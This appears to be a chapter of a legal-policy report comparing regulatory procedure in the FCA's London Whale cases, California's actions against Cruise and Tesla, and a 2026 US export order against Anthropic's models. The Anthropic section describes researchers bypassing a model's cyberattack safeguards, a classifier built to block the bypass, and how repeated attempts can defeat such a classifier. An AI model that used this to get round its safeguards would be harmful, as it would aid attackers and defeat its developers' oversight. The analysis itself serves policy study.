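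This test is practical because the FCA can apply it by reading its own draft. Under the Court of Appeal's test, it would have had to guess what a manager's colleagues and competitors knew. Dozens of employees might have claimed a right to see the evidence, and any of them could have delayed a settlement. The FCA was already facing several similar complaints, according to the National Law Review's *UK Supreme Court Confirms London Whale Notices Did Not Identify Achilles Macris*.

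WilmerHale's *The decision in Macris* criticises the majority for preferring the regulator's convenience to due process. The test does let the FCA avoid the duty by choosing a vaguer label, even when everyone in the business knows whom it means. This problem would be common with AI developers, because a phrase such as "the team that approved the release" may describe three or four people whom the whole industry could name.

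Findings are also less accurate when the regulator doesn't hear from a manager whom the firm is ready to blame. That manager knows the facts and has a strong reason to dispute the firm's version, and the regulator otherwise lacks an informed opponent to the firm. For example, the FCA's 2016 notice about Macris records that he refused to approve the trading plan in January, told his superiors that the bank did not need it, and lost the argument. A bank negotiating its own settlement has little reason to press that point.

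The 2016 notice fined Macris £792,900 for failing to be open with the regulator at the meeting and on the call. He had also settled, so no tribunal tested that account either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged two of the traders with fraud in August 2013, a month before it announced its settlement with the bank (Canellos, 2013, *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan*). American prosecutors had also charged them. The authorities dropped these cases in 2017, after prosecutors decided they could no longer rely on their main witness. The penalties of more than $900 million are therefore based on an account that the bank accepted and no court examined at trial.

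The FCA could reduce the problem without reopening the Supreme Court's test. It has the power to interview a firm's employees. Before settling, it could show managers the passages that describe them and ask for comments within a short deadline. This would not give the managers a right to see the evidence or go to a tribunal, but the FCA would hear from someone who had not agreed to the text.

### Skilled-person reviews

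JPMorgan's management set the scope of its own review in May 2012 and left out important parts of the bank's control staff. Under section 166 of the same Act, the FCA can set the scope itself and order a report from a skilled person, an outside expert of the kind Ofcom can also use. Most skilled persons are accounting, consulting or law firms.

The FCA can hire the reviewer directly, or the firm can propose one and sign the contract once the FCA approves. The firm pays either way. Firms hired the reviewer in 26 of the 31 reviews that the FCA ordered in the year to March 2026, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. They also did so in all eight reviews ordered between April and June 2026.

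The cost varies widely. The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. But three reviews of insurance businesses cost only £624,784 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. A large bank can easily afford this, but a review might cost a small company more than the likely fine.

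When the firm signs the contract, the reviewer has duties to both the firm and the regulator. Under the FCA's rules, the contract must require the reviewer to cooperate with the FCA. It must also release the reviewer from confidentiality so that the reviewer can report concerns directly to the FCA. The FCA must be able to enforce these terms itself.

The firm's customers have much weaker rights. Barclays appointed the accounting firm KPMG as a skilled person to check its compensation offers to businesses it had mis-sold interest-rate products to. One of them, Holmcroft Properties, thought the process unfair and sought judicial review of KPMG's decision. The Court of Appeal held in 2018 that KPMG's role was not public enough for judicial review, although Barclays could not make an offer without KPMG's approval.

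### Whether the firm should choose its reviewer

A reviewer that depends on the firm for its fee, and perhaps for later work, has a reason to soften its findings. In 2014 New York's Department of Financial Services found that PricewaterhouseCoopers had removed a warning from a report to the regulator on the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi's money transfers after pressure from the bank, which had hired it. PricewaterhouseCoopers paid $25 million and accepted a two-year ban on some consulting work, but maintained that the report had disclosed the relevant facts.

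The FCA responds that it controls the most important parts of the process. It sets the questions, can reject the firm's candidate, and can appoint its own reviewer if it doubts the independence of the firm's choice. *Skilled person reviews* states that the FCA assesses conflicts of interest when it runs a tender. Reviewers also have a reason to keep the FCA's trust, because they would lose this work if it stopped approving them. Only 11 reviewers carried out the 31 reviews in 2025/26.

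These controls are better at preventing an obviously unsuitable appointment than a cautious report. The FCA can see from a list of past contracts that a candidate advised the bank on the system under review, but it cannot easily tell whether a reviewer called a failure "an area for improvement" because a partner hoped to sell the bank something else next year. A bank may also spend far more on a consulting firm's other services than the firm will ever earn from the FCA's reviews.

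Who pays the reviewer matters less than who selects and can dismiss it. The FCA can make the firm pay even when the FCA appoints the reviewer itself, so direct appointment would remove much of the conflict at little public expense. It would take more of the FCA's time, because the FCA must follow public procurement law and manage the contract, whereas a firm can hire whomever the FCA approves. Letting the firm appoint the reviewer to save that time may be reasonable when the firm admits a problem and wants help fixing it, but it is harder to justify when the reviewer's findings could lead to a fine.

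When the firm chooses the reviewer, the FCA could require the reviewer to send each draft to the FCA and the firm at the same time. The FCA could then see what changed after the firm commented, which would address the kind of editing alleged in New York. Outside assessors whom AI companies admit voluntarily, such as the research group METR, face the same difficulty, but no regulator approves their appointment or sets their questions.

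A skilled person also needs to understand what they are reviewing. Accountants have long experience of checking valuations against market prices. A reviewer at JPMorgan in March 2012 could have compared the traders' figures with quotes from several dealers, then recalculated the VaR from the bank's data and found the error in the formula. The reviewer would have needed the bank's records for both checks, but not the bank's opinion of its own model.

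## Cruise and Tesla before California regulators, 2023–2026

In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Cruise had video of the whole event but told most officials only about the collision, not the dragging. Two years later, Tesla had a full hearing before a judge over the names of its driver-assistance software. In that case, the most important evidence was public.

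Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, needed permits from two state bodies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test and operate driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers in them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, investigates vehicle defects and requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars.

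### The collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles an hour.

Much of the public evidence comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car's software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but a map error caused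 the software to keep looking for somewhere to stop. The car stopped permanently only after it detected that one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others.

Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards. Cruise therefore had a good defence for hitting her but a poor one for dragging her. Early news stories blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan, and Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct them.

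### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood behind the car. The full 45-second recording from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone until 6:28. By then an engineer, Matt Wood, had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues in a company chat channel at 3:45. Managers discussed the dragging at two meetings early that morning, which a total of 109 named people attended.

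Cruise then briefed officials one group after another.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When they received a copy of the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Played a video that cut out; did not mention the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol | Played a video, but the two sides dispute how much of it; did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | Played the full video several times and answered questions about the dragging | Watched it on 3 October |
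| CPUC | Described the collision by telephone; did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| Journalists | Showed a 21-second clip that ended before the dragging | Cruise declined to share it |

Cruise's staff had prepared for questions about the dragging, which a Cruise lawyer called the "biggest issue candidly" in notes of a meeting just before the NHTSA call. But they planned to have Wood play the video and let it "speak for itself", and to explain the dragging only if someone asked. During the call, Wood's home internet connection kept failing. He paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from NHTSA or Cruise mentioned the dragging.

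The DMV meeting an hour later went much the same way. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague at the meeting said Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". The DMV could not infer anything bad from Cruise's silence, because it did not know that the car had moved a second time.

The two sides still disagree about what the DMV saw. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting said Wood had played the full video. Cruise's security staff examined his computer but could not determine whether he had. A full video that froze after the first stop would fit both accounts. Quinn Emanuel thought the evidence favoured Cruise on this point, but it had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and none of the regulators.

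Accounts also differ on how obvious the dragging was. Two people familiar with the video said it was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Yet the city officials, who watched the video that afternoon without connection problems, noticed the movement and had Wood replay it as many as six times. A Cruise employee who was also seeing it for the first time compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

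### How the dragging came to light

NHTSA's staff found the dragging when they reviewed their copy of the video. *Forbes* reported it on 6 October, after a San Francisco politician told a reporter about it. The DMV learned of it from another government agency.

On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise to provide, by the next day, a nine-camera recording starting a minute before the impact and running until police had the car switched off. At a meeting on 13 October, Cruise instead showed officials a nine-minute video with six camera views. The missing views included the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. A DMV official said Cruise seemed to have skipped part of the recording, and another asked for the nine-camera version. Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

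NHTSA had obtained the same file ten days earlier by sending Cruise an upload link at the end of their first meeting. The DMV had relied on a viewing, so it had no copy to check and no record of what it had seen. A regulator that asks for the original file at the first meeting avoids both problems.

Cruise's written reports, like its briefings, were inadequate. NHTSA's rules require a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal drafted Cruise's first report without knowing about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add it. The ten-day report also left it out. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report, at GM's urging, after the DMV had suspended its permits. Cruise filed no written account of the accident with the DMV because it understood the department's collision form to cover only cars on a testing permit, and this car had a deployment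 permit.

### Suspension before a hearing

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. This interim measure took effect immediately. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would then have had to hold within 21 days, but the suspension would have continued in the meantime.

The DMV suspended the deployment permit for two reasons. It found the cars unsafe for the public, because one had driven on with a person underneath, and it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing this. The safety finding was a good reason to act before a hearing, since nobody disputed that the car had moved and other cars ran the same software. The misrepresentation finding was less urgent, and a hearing could have tested whether a company misrepresents something by playing a video, or trying to, without mentioning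 the worst part.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that the suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show the department that it had corrected the faults before it could resume. In effect, Cruise now had the burden of persuasion, and delay hurt the company because it could not run driverless taxis in California while it contested the DMV's case. The maker of Makena, by contrast, could keep selling its drug while it contested the FDA's case.

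The suspension gave the DMV far more leverage than its letter of 10 October had. With the order, the DMV sent Cruise a list of demands, including an analysis of the accident's cause, proof that Cruise had tested its changes, an explanation of why it had not shared complete data, and everything it had given NHTSA. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including private messages that officials would otherwise have struggled to obtain. But its clients were Cruise and GM, which did not ask it to assess whether the cars were safe. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that the data were complete.

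### The Public Utilities Commission's case

In December 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave Cruise notice by ordering it to "show cause" why it should not face penalties. According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days and then claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information". Cruise had to file a sworn reply and send representatives to answer questions under oath. If no representative appeared, the CPUC would treat the allegations as admitted.

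The CPUC did not have to prove that Cruise meant to mislead it. Under its rules, a company can break the duty of honesty by leaving out facts the commission needs to understand an event. In this respect the rule resembles the British Principle 11. Cruise answered the CPUC's formal request for information on 19 October, the day it was due, but the commission counted the 15 days from the telephone call on 3 October.

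The analyst who took that call said in a sworn declaration, which the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) attached to its order, that Cruise's representative did not show her a video or offer to share one. He said he had offered and she had declined. Internal Cruise messages from before the dispute partly support him. Questioning both of them under oath would have been a sensible way to decide who was right.

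In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to settle the case and proposed mediation. The judge refused mediation because Cruise was the only party and would be "negotiating against and with itself", as the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) put it. He replaced the planned evidentiary hearing with one about the settlement and suggested a higher figure. When he told Cruise's executives to "take the hint", they immediately raised the offer to $112,500, according to JNY Law's *What to Know*.

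The CPUC approved the $112,500 penalty in June 2024, which Claims Journal (2024) reported as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days. San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation. The commission declined and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Settling saved time, but the city's objection was reasonable, because the commission penalised Cruise for an incomplete account and then relied mainly on the company's own investigation to explain why it was incomplete.

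### The fines and the cost of losing the permit

The federal penalties were larger.

| Penalty | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, for withholding information | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| Criminal fine, for a false report to NHTSA | November 2024 | $500,000 |
| Total | | $2,112,500 |

Cruise's criminal fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to certain terms. The charge was providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

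Quinn Emanuel had concluded ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. It argued that a company hiding the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA the same day. That is a fair point about the meetings, but it does not explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports. Cruise's later admission deserves more weight because it went against the company's interest. But the admission was also a condition of avoiding a trial, so no jury decided which employees intended what.

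The three penalties together were small for a company of Cruise's size. The Verge Today's *Cruise robotaxi criminal fine falsify report pedestrian* (2024) reports that, according to GM, Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, while its fleet was out of service. That is about $4.7 million a day, so the penalties equalled less than half a day's losses. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist.

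The $435 million overstates what the suspension cost, since Cruise would have spent heavily on developing its cars anyway. Cruise had also recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and voluntarily stopped driverless operations in other states. But losing the permit halted its business in San Francisco and ended its plans to expand there. In December 2023 Cruise cut 24% of its staff, and much of its senior leadership left. NBC Bay Area reported that the CPUC's approval of the settlement did not restore Cruise's permission to carry passengers.

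Losing a permit is therefore a much stronger threat than a fine. Whether it encourages disclosure depends on how the regulator treats a company that is open from the start. The DMV's safety finding would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting. If a company expects the same suspension either way, it may as well stay quiet and hope nobody notices. The threat encourages more disclosure if a company that reports a fault promptly can expect a shorter or narrower restriction than one that waits for officials to find it.

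### Tesla's hearing over Autopilot

The DMV also licenses companies to make and sell cars in California. It accused Tesla of breaking state law by advertising its software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The software steers and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. The DMV seems to have opened its files in 2021, judging by the case numbers.

Judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in Oakland in July 2025. Tesla did not dispute what the cars could do. Matthew Benedetto, one of its lawyers, said at the hearing that cars with Full Self-Driving were "currently not capable of driving themselves", according to Webull. That left the judge to decide whether the names would mislead a buyer. She found that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive for years and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in California. She also recommended suspending its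 licence to make cars at its Fremont factory, according to Automotive Report's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*.

The DMV adopted her conclusions on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It let Tesla keep manufacturing and gave the company time to change its advertising before the sales suspension took effect. Reports of the deadline differ. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported that Tesla had 90 days to comply or appeal, while Mexico Business News' *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads* reported that it had 60 days to revise its wording. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had taken the required action and would avoid the suspension.

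A trial-type hearing suited this dispute because the DMV could prove its case with public advertisements. Both sides knew the evidence before the hearing began, so they could spend five days arguing about what the words meant. Tesla could not weaken the case by withholding a file. Years of delay did not destroy any evidence, although buyers kept seeing the advertisements.

In the Cruise case, an investigation had to come before a hearing. Video could show that the car had moved, but only the car's internal data could show that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cross-examining a Cruise engineer about that mistake would have been of little use to a DMV lawyer who did not know it had happened. A hearing would have been more useful later, for deciding what people had said at the meetings and on the telephone, because those questions turned on memory and honesty, and even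 Cruise's own staff disagreed about them.

The DMV also kept the Tesla case simple by alleging misleading advertising rather than unsafe software. To prove that the software was unsafe, it would probably have needed crash records and driving data from Tesla's own systems, and the hearing would have had some of the same difficulties as the Cruise case. A misleading-advertising charge is easier to prove, but it leads to a change in the advertising. The judge did not have to decide how often the software makes dangerous mistakes.

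### California's rules since April 2026

The California DMV changed its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) describes the changes as the most significant since the department first allowed driverless cars in 2018. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the new rules expand collision reporting and require companies to report system failures, hard braking, immobilised cars and miles driven.

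The DMV can also send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice", which requires it to submit information about traffic violations, risky driving and other problems but does not set out a case against it. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car have been able to issue a separate notice of noncompliance. The company then has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

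An information notice would have helped the DMV on 10 October 2023, when it asked for the nine-camera recording and Cruise decided not to send it that night. It would have helped less a week earlier, because the department had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The police notice might not have applied, because the police report on the accident cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and called the Nissan's driver "most at fault".

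Cruise sent the DMV no written account of the accident, and the rules did not require one. Wider collision reporting could have required an account but would not have guaranteed an honest one. NHTSA already required companies to describe accidents, and Cruise left the dragging out of two reports. The federal rule made the omission easy to prove afterwards because NHTSA could compare the reports with the video. Regular figures on hard braking and system failures help identify patterns across a fleet, but a single entry for the night of 2 October would not have revealed that a woman was under the car.

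The DMV's new power to restrict part of a company's operations may encourage disclosure more than its other new powers. The DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather. If it had held this power in 2023 and trusted Cruise's account, it could have let the company keep a smaller fleet on the road at low speed while engineers fixed the software. An operator that reports a fault early can now hope for restrictions instead of a full suspension.

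A more direct remedy would be to require operators to send the DMV the complete camera recording within hours of any collision that injures someone, along with the car's record of what its software detected and decided. Cruise had the video ready less than five hours after the accident. The department would need secure storage, staff who could read the data, and a way to protect the privacy of injured people. But under such a rule, its officials could have watched the recording as often as they needed, without depending on an engineer's home internet connection.

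## The US orders against Anthropic, 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. When California suspended Cruise's permits, it explained its reasons and told the company how to get a hearing. The Commerce Department told Anthropic much less. Anthropic controlled the models and knew the most about how they behaved, but it had to guess what evidence the government was relying on.

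Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems. Anthropic was already in court over a separate order in which the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. In both disputes, the government acted before arguing about its reasons.

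### From Amazon's warning to the return of service

A week before Anthropic released the models, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to new AI models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had already let government testers try to get past Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had then approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

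| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive reportedly warns senior officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its order; Anthropic shuts down both models for all customers |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials in Washington |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
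| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores service |

Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

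The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

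In a letter two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress". The letter allowed organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until the Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June.

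### The powers the department used

Early accounts of the legal basis conflict because the letter was secret at first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), written before the letter leaked, described a power to control exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, but the letter relied on other powers.

Reporters who had seen the letter described it differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). The accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a legal category of risk but gave no facts to show that the risk existed.

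The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

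Both grounds fit the order awkwardly. Section 744.22 concerns listed countries such as China, Russia and Iran, but the order applied to every foreign national, including a Canadian with no link to any of them. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence worldwide.

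Section 4817 lets the department control technologies that several agencies have jointly identified through a process that must "include a notice and comment period" (text on FindLaw). On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

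It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

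The department could reply that a model's answers can reveal its technology. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

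Rozenshtein (2026) suggested another theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use by foreigners. The letter named the models but did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

No court had tested these arguments when the department withdrew the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers and that the models produce "informational materials", such as publications, which American sanctions law protects. Section 4817 itself bars controls on any technology this protection covers, so the second argument may be stronger than the Harvard essay suggests. The essay treats the protection as a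 limit that export regulations lack.

### Notice and review under export law

Export law did not require the department to warn Anthropic or hear from it before acting. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts most export-control decisions from the main procedural sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The exemption covers the Act's rules on public comment and hearings, and its general right to judicial review.

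Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", so the company would have had the burden of persuasion. The rule also requires applicants to provide everything they know about the military intelligence use or user in question. If Anthropic knew of no foreign intelligence agency using Fable 5, it would have had nothing to provide, and Lutnick had not told it which agency he had in mind.

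Anthropic could also have appealed within 45 days. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules, the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, whose own boss had signed the letter under review in this case. The Under Secretary can refuse to hold a hearing, may consider documents the company has never seen, and must decide within "a reasonable time". The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The decision must include written reasons, so an appellant may get a proper explanation only when the appeal is over.

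Anthropic's remaining option was a lawsuit. Courts can generally consider whether an agency has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, even where the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. But if the department relied on classified information, the export rules let it show the judge that information without showing the company.

Cruise could have demanded a hearing within 21 days. Anthropic instead made its case in private meetings, which a person close to the company said took place virtually every day. The meetings worked quickly, and the department withdrew the order after 18 days, before the deadline for an appeal. But nobody outside the meetings can tell which evidence persuaded the department, so the next developer cannot learn from them what the department will accept.

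The House members' letter nearly lists what a proper notice would have contained. The members asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding, the technical tests behind it and the names of the bodies that ran them. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem before the order, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. A notice answering these questions would have let Anthropic contest the evidence or start fixing the problem.

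### What each side says happened on 12 June

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had examined a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and thought the weaknesses found in other software using the bypass were minor and already known. People close to Anthropic told reporters that officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving any details.

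Officials described Anthropic as uncooperative. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company for help and used export controls as a last resort.

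A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). An official familiar with the calls claimed the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

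Some of this conflict may come from the words "fix it or withdraw". Politico reported that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model that afternoon while offering to repair it, which would leave officials remembering the refusal and the company remembering the offer. As with Cruise's telephone call to the California commission, the dispute is about what was said in a conversation, and a short written request would have prevented most of it.

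The two sides also disagreed about how much the bypass could do. Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the bypass allowed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. The urgency depended on who was right, because if anyone with an account could use Mythos 5's full abilities, even a weekend's delay might have been dangerous.

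Officials did not need to be sure before acting. If, for example, a full bypass would cause $500 million of damage a day and a shutdown would cost Anthropic and its customers $20 million a day, shutting the model down is worthwhile when the chance that the bypass is full exceeds 4%. An official who had just heard from Amazon might reasonably have put the chance higher. But if several days of testing reduced it to 1%, the shutdown would cost four times the damage it was expected to prevent. An interim measure based on early evidence should therefore expire within days unless the government can support it with something better, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice".

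The need for speed also does not explain why officials withheld details from Anthropic. Publishing a bypass could help attackers, but the developer has to know about it to fix it. Amazon was Anthropic's partner, so sharing its report would not have exposed a spy or an intercepted message. Officials may have had other evidence that was harder to share. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, though it was unclear on what evidence. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

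Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the procedure before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter did not need their formal approval.

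That is a good answer for section 744.22, which gives the power to BIS alone. It is weaker for section 4817, because the controls there apply to technologies that an interagency process has identified. Kessler's position also means that a company gets less protection against a decision to restrict a product than against a licensing decision, although the restriction does the immediate damage.

### CAISI's test and Anthropic's commitments

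When a committee member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models. His answer leaves open whether CAISI had examined the bypass before the letter went out. If Amazon first raised the matter on Thursday, CAISI had less than two days to do so.

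CAISI's part in ending the dispute is clearer. Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the reported bypass. A classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the new one stops the bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

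This verdict raises the question of why the model had to go offline under the original order if the old safeguards were also extraordinarily strong. They may have been strong overall but had a single gap. A regulator might be right to act on such a gap, because attackers look for the weakest point and can share it once they find it.

A 99% success rate also provides less protection than it seems to if attackers can keep trying. If one attempt in 100 gets through, and attempts are independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the information that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI would have to read the answers as well as count them to check that claim.

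Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one software weakness. All eight models it tested could, including some of its own older and smaller models and some from its competitors. Anthropic chose this test, and it shows only that the results in the report were not unusual. It does not rule out that the bypass could produce something worse. But most of these models were available to the public, so CAISI or Amazon could repeat the test without relying on Anthropic's records.

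Anthropic does not pay CAISI, whereas many of the skilled persons who review British banks are paid by the banks they review. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so it would have been in a difficult position if its tests had shown that the Secretary was wrong. An assessor independent of both the company and the department would have been more convincing to outsiders, provided it could get access to the models as quickly.

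Lutnick withdrew the order after Anthropic committed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

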